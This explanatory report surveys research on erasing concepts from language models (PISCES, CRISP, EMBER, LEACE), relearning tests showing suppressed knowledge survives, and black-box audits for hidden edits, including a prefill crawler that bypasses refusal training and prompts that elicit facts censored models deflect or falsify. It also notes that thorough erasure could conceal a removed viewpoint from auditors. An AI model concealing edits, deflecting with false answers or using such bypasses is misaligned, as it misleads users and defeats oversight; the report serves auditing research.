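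Glass and colleagues tested how permanent such edits are. In one experiment, they strengthened a direction for brevity in five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked for brief summaries, the edited models averaged 60.7 tokens, down from 107.8. The researchers then trained the edited models further on a general collection of example answers. The three Llama models stayed brief, but Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. Across all their experiments, further training reversed only 0.4% of the edit's change to the weights on average, so the models that regained their old behaviour did so through other changes to the weights. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model may therefore undo an edit's visible effect while leaving the edit itself in the weights.

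### From a feature to the weights behind it

An SAE offers narrower targets than a single direction, but its features are not parts of the model, so an editor must first work out which weights produce them. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this with FeatureErase, a method that uses the SAE to find the MLP units that a feature is spread across and sets the matching weights to zero. They tested it by teaching two Gemma 2 models 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's Social Security number, and then trying to erase them.

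After FeatureErase, the 2-billion-parameter model failed about 80% of questions on the private facts and nearly as many when the questions were reworded. After zeroing whole units, as earlier methods did, it failed about 60% of the original questions and 25% of the reworded ones. But after FeatureErase, the model answered only about 60% of unrelated questions correctly. Zeroing a weight removes everything it contributed, including what had nothing to do with the target. Chen and colleagues describe this way of mapping features to weights as suboptimal.

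Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed a method that removes only the unwanted part of a group of weights. They call it PISCES, and it starts from the fact that an MLP's output is a sum:

output = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Each u is a vector of weights stored in the file, and each a is a number that the model computes from the current text. Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 of these vectors in every layer. A single vector usually mixes several concepts, so the method uses an SAE to split it into features. The SAE was trained on MLP outputs rather than weights, but it can also decompose the u vectors because the outputs are sums of them.

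The editor then chooses the features that represent the concept. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output table gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, showing which words the feature promotes or suppresses. For the culture of Greece, the researchers picked the tokens "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" by hand. A program added variants, including the German "Griechenland", and searched for features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens overlapped with the list. The researchers then checked the candidates, which took less than a minute per concept. They kept a feature that listed forms of "Greek" in several languages and rejected one that mixed "Greece" with "Italians", "Egyptians" and "Tajikistan". They also dropped any feature whose removal clearly harmed general knowledge.

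Two settings, τ and μ, control the edit. Let m be the strength of a chosen feature in one vector, and M its greatest strength in any vector. The method edits a vector only if m is at least τM, and then replaces m with −μM. If M is 5, τ is 0.4 and μ is 10, it edits every vector in which the feature has a strength of 2 or more and sets that strength to −50. The threshold limits how many vectors are edited because an SAE copies each vector imperfectly, and the errors would add up if the method rewrote every vector. The replacement value is negative because setting a feature to zero often proved too weak in run-time clamping.

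The value of a is sometimes negative, in which case a vector pointing towards Harry Potter suppresses that concept. Making the feature negative would then strengthen the concept. The researchers therefore run texts about the concept through the model, note the usual sign of each a, and reverse the replacement where necessary.

Finally, the method rebuilds each edited vector from its features and replaces the old vector u with the new one, u′. Each replacement changes the layer's output by a(u′ − u). When a text has nothing to do with the concept, a should be close to zero, and so should the change. The edit should therefore mainly affect text related to the concept, without separate software to switch it on or off. On unrelated text, the edited model matches the original only approximately, because even a small a changes the output slightly.

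### What PISCES removed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including golf, uranium and guns, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared PISCES with RMU, with ELM, which trains a small set of added weights, and with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which rewrite individual facts. For each method, concept and model, they tried 100 combinations of settings and picked the best one using separate validation questions. They also tested the edited models on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter, and on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

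The table gives the scores as percentages of the original model's, with Llama first and Gemma second.

| Method | The concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | The concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 7.7 / 14.3 | 87.6 / 84.1 | 99.4 / 97.2 | 65.4 / 51.5 |
| RMU | 8.3 / 21.8 | 86.7 / 77.2 | 99.3 / 92.3 | 93.2 / 79.4 |
| ELM | 21.2 / 15.0 | 71.1 / 53.9 | 98.2 / 89.3 | 103.1 / 85.4 |
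| MEMIT | 24.5 / 16.1 | 58.7 / 38.0 | 92.8 / 56.9 | 100.8 / 52.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 73.6 / 24.5 | 77.2 / 40.1 | 80.7 / 57.0 | 102.3 / 79.5 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU differ by less than one point in each of the first three columns, well within the margins of error. PISCES has a clear advantage only in the relearning test, in which the researchers briefly trained the edited models on texts about the concept, after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. The RMU version then recovered almost all of its original accuracy, while the PISCES version recovered to 65.4% of its own. Even 65.4% is a large recovery after such filtering, and it suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. Adversarial prompts, which the researchers tried on five concepts, had almost no effect on accuracy. The remaining knowledge appeared when they retrained the weights, which a user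 with black-box access can't do.

The edited models often gave fluent, wrong answers. After the Harry Potter edit, Gemma said Draco Malfoy's father was Lionel instead of Lucius, an error that only someone who knows the books would notice. When asked for Ireland's best-selling rock band, it named the Beatles as the best-selling band in the UK. Models edited with ELM or RMU were more likely to call the question a riddle or a joke, which any user would find odd.

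A retest makes the results look somewhat weaker. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), which shares two authors with the PISCES paper, applied PISCES to eight concepts and asked each question in both open and multiple-choice form. With settings chosen for open questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 11.0% on those questions, but only from 86.2% to 76.0% when the same questions came with four options. The model could usually still recognise answers it could no longer produce. Choosing the settings for multiple-choice questions instead lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 51.5%, still about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

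### The need for clean features

The averages combine very different results for different concepts. On Gemma, accuracy fell to 2.7% of its original level for ancient Rome and 3.8% for golf, but only to 36.8% for uranium and 40% for pornography. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rated how well the selected features matched each concept, and concepts with better matches tended to have less accuracy remaining (a correlation of −0.72). None of the seven features selected for uranium represented uranium specifically, and one, for example, covered nuclear matters in general.

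Using more features did more damage to the model's other abilities. The edit for guns used 17, the most of any concept, and left Gemma with 84.9% of its original MMLU score and 64.5% of its original accuracy on similar subjects. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise finds that the method's advantage depends on features that isolate the concept, and notes that the method leaves the attention parts of the model unedited.

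Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing one concept from Llama takes about a tenth as many operations as RMU, and that erasing further concepts adds almost none. The estimate excludes training the SAEs, but other groups have published SAEs for both models. They warn that people could use the method for censorship or to suppress legitimate knowledge, although they believe its benefits outweigh this risk.

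### Training the suppression in

CRISP, the method of Ashuach and colleagues, lets training find the new weights instead of calculating them. It selects features automatically from two collections of text, one on the unwanted subject and one on harmless related material. It first takes the features that are active on many more tokens in the unwanted texts, and then keeps those whose total activation there is also much higher. A small set of added weights then learns to minimise a combined penalty:

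L = αL₁ + βL₂ + γL₃

L₁ measures how active the chosen features are on the unwanted texts. L₂ measures how far the model's activations on harmless texts have moved from the original model's. L₃ measures the same shift on a few sentences close to the unwanted subject, to keep the model's writing fluent there. The coefficients α, β and γ set the balance among the three terms. Because L₂ and L₃ compare the model with a frozen copy of the original, training directly rewards the edited model for resembling the original everywhere except on the target.

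Ashuach and colleagues tested the method on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 68.29% to 30.93%, where guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy on ordinary school and college biology fell from 76.81% to 74.13%, and its MMLU score from 61.15% to 60.28%. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 55.26% to 29.67%, while its MMLU score was practically unchanged.

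Writing quality on related topics declined more. An AI judge scored the fluency of Llama's answers to prompts on biological topics, from "genetics" to "infection", on a scale from 0 to 2. The average fell from 1.24 to 0.77, compared with 0.56 for RMU. A user who asked about infections might therefore notice clumsier answers, even though benchmark scores had barely changed.

An outsider who checked a list of suppressed features by their labels could also easily misjudge what the edit was for. In Gemma, CRISP suppressed one feature that a public database labels as related to flowers and another that it labels as related to financial crises. But the first was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues do not guarantee that CRISP removes knowledge completely.

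### Editing the words themselves

PISCES edits MLPs and, like the other methods in its comparison, leaves the token embeddings unchanged. Suslik and colleagues suspected this was one reason erased knowledge returns so easily. If the embedding for "Hogwarts" already connects it with wizards and magic, the model has less to relearn.

Their method, EMBER, takes the tokens from 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones. It expresses each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions, each of which it allows to contribute to only 1% of the tokens. It then picks out the directions that belong mainly to the concept's tokens, asks a language model to confirm the match, and subtracts them:

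e′ = e − δ(y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

Here e is a token's embedding, each z is a direction for the concept, each y is the amount of it in this token, and δ is the strength of the edit. Across 18 concepts, the edits changed 31 to 86 tokens in Gemma and 22 to 174 in Llama, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Used alone, EMBER reduced Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8%. Adding random noise of matching size to the same embeddings reduced it only to 76.9%, so the direction of the change matters as well as the choice of tokens. EMBER's larger benefit came from combining it with other methods. Adding it to RMU lowered accuracy after relearning from 70% to 47%, and adding it to CRISP lowered it from 76% to 52%. The combination most resistant to relearning, among those tested, paired EMBER with projections that remove concept directions from the MLP matrices. Its accuracy was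 29.1% before relearning and 35% afterwards.

Edits to individual words leave recognisable gaps in the model's answers. After the Harry Potter edit, Gemma correctly described Prince Harry but requested more context when asked who the main character in Harry Potter is. After Valentine's Day was erased, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose, but it began describing a style of music when asked to define romance and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Answers broke down more often for words more closely tied to the concept, including with methods that left the embeddings unchanged. The edit covers only English tokens, so it would not suppress the concept when a user brings it up in another language. Suslik and colleagues warn that an erasure that is hard to reverse could also be used to suppress legitimate information.

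### Why general benchmarks miss these edits

A precise edit is designed to have little effect on a general benchmark, and it does. In the retest with settings chosen for open questions, PISCES lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.0% to 64.5%, or about five questions out of 1,000. With 1,000 questions, sampling alone gives a score near 65% a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so an auditor could not tell such a drop from chance.

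Questions on subjects similar to the removed concept reveal more. In the same test, Llama's accuracy on them fell from 78.5% to 65.0%, a drop large enough to detect with 50 questions per concept, averaged over eight concepts. However, an auditor has to guess roughly which subject is missing and needs a baseline, because 65.0% looks unremarkable without the original model's 78.5%. An auditor who has the original model's file can compare the weights directly instead.

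The erasure experiments all targeted whole subjects or specific facts, in models with at most 9 billion parameters. None removed a single argument from a debate, as in the case of the library's chatbot, so they don't show that a weight edit could do this cleanly. If it could, general benchmarks would be even less useful for detecting the edit. A multiple-choice test only measures whether the model picks the correct answer, so the chatbot would lose no marks for leaving out the case against raising the minimum wage.

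## Whether the concept is gone or only unsaid

A concept may remain in an edited model's activations or weights even when the model no longer mentions it. A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence of removal, and researchers have proved removal in one narrow sense.

### What a proof of removal covers

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out when a linear probe can't get any information about a concept from a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Let X be the activation for a piece of text, and let Z be 1 if the text contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex penalty, no linear probe can use X to predict Z with a lower average penalty than a constant guess. Convex penalties include the ones researchers commonly use to train probes.

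Belrose and colleagues proved that linear guardedness is equivalent to a condition that an editor can check directly:

Cov(X, Z) = 0

Each number in the activation must have zero covariance with the label, which means its average must be the same in texts with the concept as in texts without it. A linear probe's average score for a group of texts depends only on the group's average activation, so both groups get the same average score. Under a convex penalty, giving every text that average score does at least as well as letting the scores vary, so the probe can't beat a constant guess.

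Many edits meet this condition, including one that sets every activation to zero. Among edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE is the one with the smallest average squared change:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Suppose each activation has two numbers that average zero overall, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, and only the first number's average depends on the concept. Setting the first number to zero would satisfy the condition, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first number with the value predicted from the second, which here equals the second number. It turns (3, 2) into (2, 2) rather than (0, 2), and its average squared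 change is 1.

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the activations that BERT, an older language model, computed for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then do no better than guess a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The profession classifier's accuracy gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose back to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations.

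The proof doesn't cover nonlinear probes. For example, one number in the activation might always be 0 in texts without the concept, and +1 or −1 equally often in texts with it. Both averages are zero, so the proof's condition of equal averages holds, but squaring the number gives 0 without the concept and 1 with it, which identifies every text. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so they could keep using a concept that no linear probe can find. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear probe's scores may rank texts with the concept above texts without it more often than chance would, although equal averages rule out an advantage on convex penalties.

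Later methods also try to block nonlinear probes. Some earlier attempts transformed the activations nonlinearly and then applied linear erasure to the result, but Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this blocks only linear probes of the transformed activations. They instead train a network to minimise a measure of statistical dependence that, in theory, is zero only when the activations and the concept are independent. Between rounds of training, they rearrange the activations so that useful information is easier to keep. Stronger erasure still removes some of that information, although less from the activations of more capable models. The researchers have to estimate the dependence from a finite sample, and they assume that any remaining pattern is smooth enough to show up there.

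*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee against nonlinear probes, provided that a network turns each activation into a code that is independent of the concept and can rebuild the activation from that code and the concept's label. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in a form as hard to decode as encrypted text.

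All these results concern activations. After an edit at layer 18, a probe at that layer may not detect the concept, while the weights of the first 17 layers still compute it from every text.

### A model that reads French but doesn't write it

Edits to SAE features usually come without any proof that the concept is gone. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 workshop paper, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed one French-specific feature in Google's Gemma 3. The model stopped producing French but kept its comprehension of French and its MMLU score. The researchers conclude that such edits change the text a model tends to produce without changing its knowledge. They ask whether other methods, including fine-tuning, work the same way.

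An earlier paper, *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports that suppressing the top two features for a language made models worse at predicting text in that language, with much less effect on other languages. This looked more like the loss of a capability. But a model predicts French text by giving high probabilities to French words, which is also how it writes French, so worse prediction doesn't show whether it can still understand French. The Gemma 3 study is more informative because it tested comprehension separately.

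The way multilingual models process text may explain the split. According to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), early layers handle the surface features of each language, middle layers represent meaning in a form shared across languages, and late layers specialise again for the output language. Editing a feature that mainly affects the choice of output language could stop the model from writing in French while it still converts French input into that shared form. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also notes that feature edits cannot change the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and some knowledge may lie there.

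Removing a language differs from removing a topic or an argument, though. Gemma 3 can express the same content in English, so its editors blocked one form of expression and left the content alone. The closest evidence for topics comes from the weight edits after which Llama could often pick out a correct answer that it no longer produced unprompted. Behaviour suppressed by clamping features can also return through other internal routes, according to HyperAI's summary of a 2026 study.

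### What came back after further training

Relearning tests are a more direct way to look for surviving knowledge. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, after standard unlearning methods rather than feature edits. They made two open models, Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B, unlearn collections of research abstracts, code and mathematics problems. One method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at predicting the chosen texts. In most tests, they then briefly retrained the model on the texts it had unlearned.

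The table shows the results of 100 successive removal requests on Yi-6B with gradient ascent, at three learning rates (the size of each training step). It gives accuracy, in percent, before removal, after removal and after relearning. The last column gives the distance, before relearning, between the original and edited models' activations on the removed texts, along the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most.

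| Learning rate | Removed texts | Other texts | Distance before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9 → 16.8 → 80.8 | 65.5 → 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 |

Judged by accuracy after removal, all three models had lost most of what they knew about the subject. With relearning, two recovered completely and the third hardly recovered at all. The distance had already separated the third model from the other two before relearning began. But the third model had also lost everything else it knew, so the editing had destroyed the model rather than removed a subject from it.

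Xu and colleagues found one exception, a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut accuracy on the removed texts from 78.9% to 37.8%, and relearning raised it only to 46.9%. Accuracy on other texts fell less, from 65.5% to 55.9%. But the relearning in this test used other texts, not the removed ones. In the main experiments, relearning on a tenth of the removed texts was enough to restore performance, so it might have done so here too.

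### Telling recovery from reteaching

Training a model on the removed texts could also teach it the material again. Some of that clearly happened in the experiments on Yi-6B, because accuracy in a few runs reached 83.8%, well above the original model's 78.9%. The middle row of the table is better evidence of hidden knowledge, because accuracy rose from 6.2% to 65.0% on the other texts, which weren't in the relearning data. Brief training on different material could hardly have created that ability from scratch.

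Reteaching can raise a model's score even on material it never learned. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) tested image classifiers that had been retrained without one of ten classes and scored 0% on the missing class. One relearning method raised that score to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class. Recovery therefore does not by itself prove that a model had hidden knowledge.

*BLUR* (2025) reports that language models regained some removed content even after training on text with little relevance to it, and regained more after training on closely related text. Barely related text can't teach the missing content, so the first result suggests the models still had it. The extra recovery from related text could mean either that the models still had that content too or that they relearned it from the text.

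Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that keeps the two apart. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly lost this fact, its weights should be no different, apart from chance, from those it would have had if the correct year were 1949. For an answer Y, original weights θ and an unlearning procedure U, the edited weights must share no information with the answer:

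I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected nearly independent facts, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They applied unlearning to all five groups, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The retraining can undo a general tendency to withhold such facts, but it doesn't supply the answers in the fifth group, so if the model gives those answers, they were still in its weights.

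Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU. For facts from the model's original training, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. As a control, they invented people with random birthdays and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the withheld birthdays was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the retraining itself taught the model very little about the facts in the test.

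The results were different when Deeb and Roger first taught a model the invented birthdays and then removed them. Recovery was below 35% after two of the three methods. They suspect that knowledge added by late fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to reverse. If so, experiments with invented facts can make an unlearning method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

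A failure to recover the facts doesn't prove they are gone. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the rest hidden. To test a milder version of this problem, Deeb and Roger trained a model to withhold the birthdays of particular people while still giving those of others. They froze half its layers during this step to keep the knowledge in the weights. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

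*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise keeps the relearning texts separate from the facts it tests. The PISCES experiment did this partly, by filtering out sentences that might answer its questions. Its recovery figures are therefore better evidence of surviving knowledge than figures from training on the removed texts would have been.

### Locating what survives

Relearning can show that knowledge survived, but not where in the model. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, looked for it in the middle layers of image classifiers. They used 12 methods to make classifiers forget one class, birds or gas pumps, and then found the SAE features specific to that class. For each picture, they replaced the edited model's values for these features with values derived from the original model, amplifying the difference tenfold. If the later layers then identified the class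 again, they concluded that the method had suppressed the knowledge rather than deleted it.

Most methods failed this test. One classifier that had learned random labels for birds went from recognising 0% of them to 100%. Another, retrained without birds, went from 0% to more than 95%. Its retraining started from a general image model that already had features for birds, so leaving bird pictures out of the last stage of training did not remove the concept. Only a method that resets some of the layers stayed at 0% in every test.

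The test has a weakness, because the restored values come from the original model. A high score shows that the edited model's later layers can still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the edited model computes those features itself. The score of 0% is also ambiguous, because layers that have started again from scratch may not respond to the original model's features.

Copying activations in the opposite direction avoids this problem. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, take activations from the unlearned model and insert them into the original, which can still decode the knowledge if they contain it. At each layer, the researchers measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. They compare this with the drop caused by activations from a model trained without the data:

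share erased = drop with the unlearned model's activations ÷ drop with the retrained model's activations

They limit each ratio to between 0 and 1 and average the ratios over the layers that carry the knowledge, giving more weight to layers that carry more of it. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model.

In one example, a small Llama model had learned to answer "I don't know" to questions about invented authors. Its score was only 0.076, which means that its activations still held nearly all of the knowledge even though it did not give the answers. The score was 0.624 for yes/no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other details.

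Lee and colleagues also compared their measure with 19 others, using 30 models trained on the data and 30 trained without it. Their measure distinguished the two groups with a score of 0.971, where 0.5 is guessing. Two measures that Xu and colleagues had used did much worse. One compares the overall geometry of two models' activations and scored 0.648, because unlearning can change that geometry without removing knowledge. The other estimates how sensitive the model is to changes in each weight and scored 0.712. The comparison didn't include the distance shown in the table above, and it used only invented facts, which may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

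Hong, Yu and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, located vectors of weights that encode particular concepts in two open models and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. The methods mostly kept the models from using these vectors. Ablating the vectors directly removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attempts to recover it.

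### Surviving knowledge as evidence

In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) class the editing of SAE features as suppression. They point out that data protection law may require real removal, while suppression may be enough to block harmful answers. Incomplete removal helps an auditor, because the surviving knowledge is a trace of the edit. Suppose the library's chatbot easily follows a reader's point about job losses but never raises job losses itself. That mismatch gives the auditor something specific to investigate, though it doesn't prove that anyone edited the model.

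A more thorough edit would leave less of this evidence. If the edited model resembled one that had never learned the argument, a relearning test would find nothing hidden, and the original model's layers would have nothing to decode. The methods that help developers permanently remove dangerous knowledge would therefore also help someone conceal that a viewpoint had been removed.

Auditors may also be unable to run the best tests. Relearning requires the weights, and Lee and colleagues' score requires the original model. Auditors can leave the retrained model out of the score if they only want to compare edits, since doing so hardly changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models. Viewpoints are harder to test for, because Deeb and Roger's test depends on facts that nobody could guess. A model with some knowledge of economics could infer that a higher minimum wage might reduce employment. If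 it produced that argument after retraining, an auditor couldn't tell whether the argument was already in the weights before retraining.

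## Searching for a missing topic with prompts alone

An auditor with black-box access can examine only the model's answers. If an edit suppresses anything, some of those answers must differ from the original model's. To find them, the auditor has to ask about the right subject and know how the original model would have answered.

### Removal must change some answer

If an edit removes anything a user could have received from the model, at least one prompt can reveal it. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the edited model. Such an edit makes P and Q differ for at least one prompt, and an auditor who collects enough answers to that prompt from both models will see the difference.

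A drastic edit is easier to detect than a mild one. Suppose the library's chatbot originally mentioned job losses in 30% of its answers about the minimum wage and now never does. If nothing had changed, the chance of nine answers in a row not mentioning job losses would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%. Nine answers would therefore be enough to make an auditor suspicious, provided that the auditor asked about the minimum wage, checked for mentions of job losses and knew the original rate.

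The auditor can't tell from this argument which prompt to send. If the edit has a gate that opens only for its topic, prompts on other subjects can't help the auditor detect it, because P and Q are equal there and both models would give each answer with the same probability. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of an edit at 10% and then reads a million answers about tax forms, which are unrelated to the edit. The chance is still 10%.

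In practice, gates misfire, and an odd answer on an unrelated subject could then reveal the edit. Weight edits also change unrelated answers slightly. But a tester can learn little from these accidental differences about what the edit was meant to suppress, and can notice the small ones only by comparing the answers with the original model's.

### How many prompts the search takes

Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 touches the edited topic and that the auditor sends prompts at random. The chance that at least one of 1,000 prompts touches the topic is:

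1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The chance of touching the topic at least once is about 9.5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 30,000 prompts. An automated tester can send that many, but touching the topic once is rarely enough, because a single answer that leaves out job losses, unlike a refusal, looks like any other short answer about wages.

To detect a viewpoint that the edit has made rarer, the auditor has to compare proportions. Let p₁ be the share of the original model's answers that mention the viewpoint and p₂ the share of the edited model's. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each model:

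n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. For a fall from 30% to 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 answers from each model. For a fall from 30% to 25%, it gives about 1,250. An auditor using random prompts would need about 2.9 million of them to collect 290 answers on the topic, so in practice the auditor needs a list of topics to ask about.

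An auditor who tests 100 unedited topics at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms. To limit the chance of any false alarm across the whole list to 5%, the auditor would need about 690 answers per topic, or 69,000 from each model.

These figures assume that the auditor can question the original model. An auditor who knew that the original share was exactly 30% would need only about 150 answers from the edited model. An auditor who has no access to the original model and doesn't know its share can't tell whether a share of 20% is the result of an edit.

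### Crawling for refused topics

A tester can get a list of topics from the model itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called the Iterated Prefill Crawler, which relies on prefilling, where the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

The crawler starts from the phrase "a sensitive topic". It asks the model about this phrase and begins the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", followed by the number one. The model then continues the list. The crawler keeps the first ten items, because longer lists tend to repeat, and discards any that closely match terms it already has.

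The model could have made up the list, so the crawler checks every new term. It asks the model to write six requests for help involving the term, then sends those requests back to the model. If the model refuses to write or answer at least half of them, the crawler counts the term as refused and can use it to start another round. Each round starts from a randomly chosen term, which leads the search into new areas. When the search ends, a language model groups the refused terms into topics.

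Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, a model whose public training data shows 36 topics it learned to refuse. They report in the abstract that the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. Both methods missed several items that aren't subjects in the usual sense, such as invitations to share a dream or requests with limits on style and length.

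The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned for reasoning, where it found political topics that nobody had given it. Asking directly did not bring up the topics that are sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party. With prefilled reasoning, the model named them, and the checks confirmed that it refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and censorship, among others.

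The method relies on prefilling. When Rager and colleagues wrote the paper, Anthropic's programming interface allowed this, but those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The crawler's results also don't show whether a developer intended a refusal or the model generalised it from other training. On the project's website, Rager and colleagues add that the crawler finds only behaviour the model can put into words. It could therefore miss a topic that a model may always refuse but never list as forbidden.

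That last limit could be serious for feature edits. DeepSeek-R1 could name its forbidden topics because the crawler's opening words bypassed its training. An edit that clamps a topic's feature whenever it activates would also act while the model was writing the list, so the edited topic might never appear on it. The crawler's published tests do not cover this case.

#### Answers that omit or deflect

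Because the crawler detects only refusals, it counts any other reply as an answer, even one that changes the subject or repeats an official position. Rager and colleagues saw such replies in DeepSeek-R1-70B, which skipped its reasoning much like the smaller models tested by Cyberey and Evans. In a balanced set of 300 responses, the model skipped reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals. The other 40% included short, harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Party's line.

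A tester who looked for skipped reasoning as well as refusals would catch more of these. But skipped reasoning is a marker only because training changed two behaviours at once. The library's chatbot answers every question about wages politely and at length, so the crawler would not report the minimum wage as a refused topic.

### Drawing out suppressed facts

Researchers can count what a model omits by checking its answers against a fixed list of facts. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) built such a list in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* to test Chinese open-weight models, which often refuse, deflect or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. Earlier tests mostly used models that researchers had trained to hide something, such as the three families of secret-keeping models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025).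 Casademunt and colleagues point out that secrets trained into a model this way may be unusually easy to find.

The researchers had a language model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and Xinjiang. They kept the 100 that the Chinese model Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. To learn what a full answer would contain, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each question 20 times and split the answers into individual facts. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that a second model judged correct, which left more than 1,500.

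Two methods worked well without access to a model's internals. Transcript completion removes the formatting that marks user and assistant turns and gives the model a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" dodges the question, a commentator criticises the reply, and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer. Few-shot prompting starts with 16 unrelated questions, each with a truthful answer that the same model gave earlier, and then asks the sensitive question.

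Each cell in the table gives two percentages, based on ten answers per question. The first is the percentage of facts that the model stated correctly more often than it contradicted. The second is the percentage that it contradicted more often than it stated correctly. GPT-4.1-mini, the source of the facts, scored 97.8 and 0.8 when asked normally.

| Model | Asked normally | Transcript completion | Few-shot prompting |
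|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8 / 22.2 | 85.1 / 7.5 | 85.9 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5 / 43.8 | 60.9 / 22.1 | 49.7 / 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1 / 24.8 | 86.7 / 2.0 | 92.0 / 3.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 / 30.8 | 91.7 / 2.2 | 87.4 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5 / 32.2 | 80.5 / 7.2 | 67.2 / 20.1 |

The prompts included none of the missing facts, so the models must already have contained them. Other methods were less reliable, and no method eliminated false answers. An instruction to be completely honest raised Qwen3-32B's first figure from 68.8% to 76.1%, while having the model continue the user's message instead of its own lowered it to 53.6%. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the best method was fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, which raised the figure from 26.5% to 73.2% but requires access to the weights.

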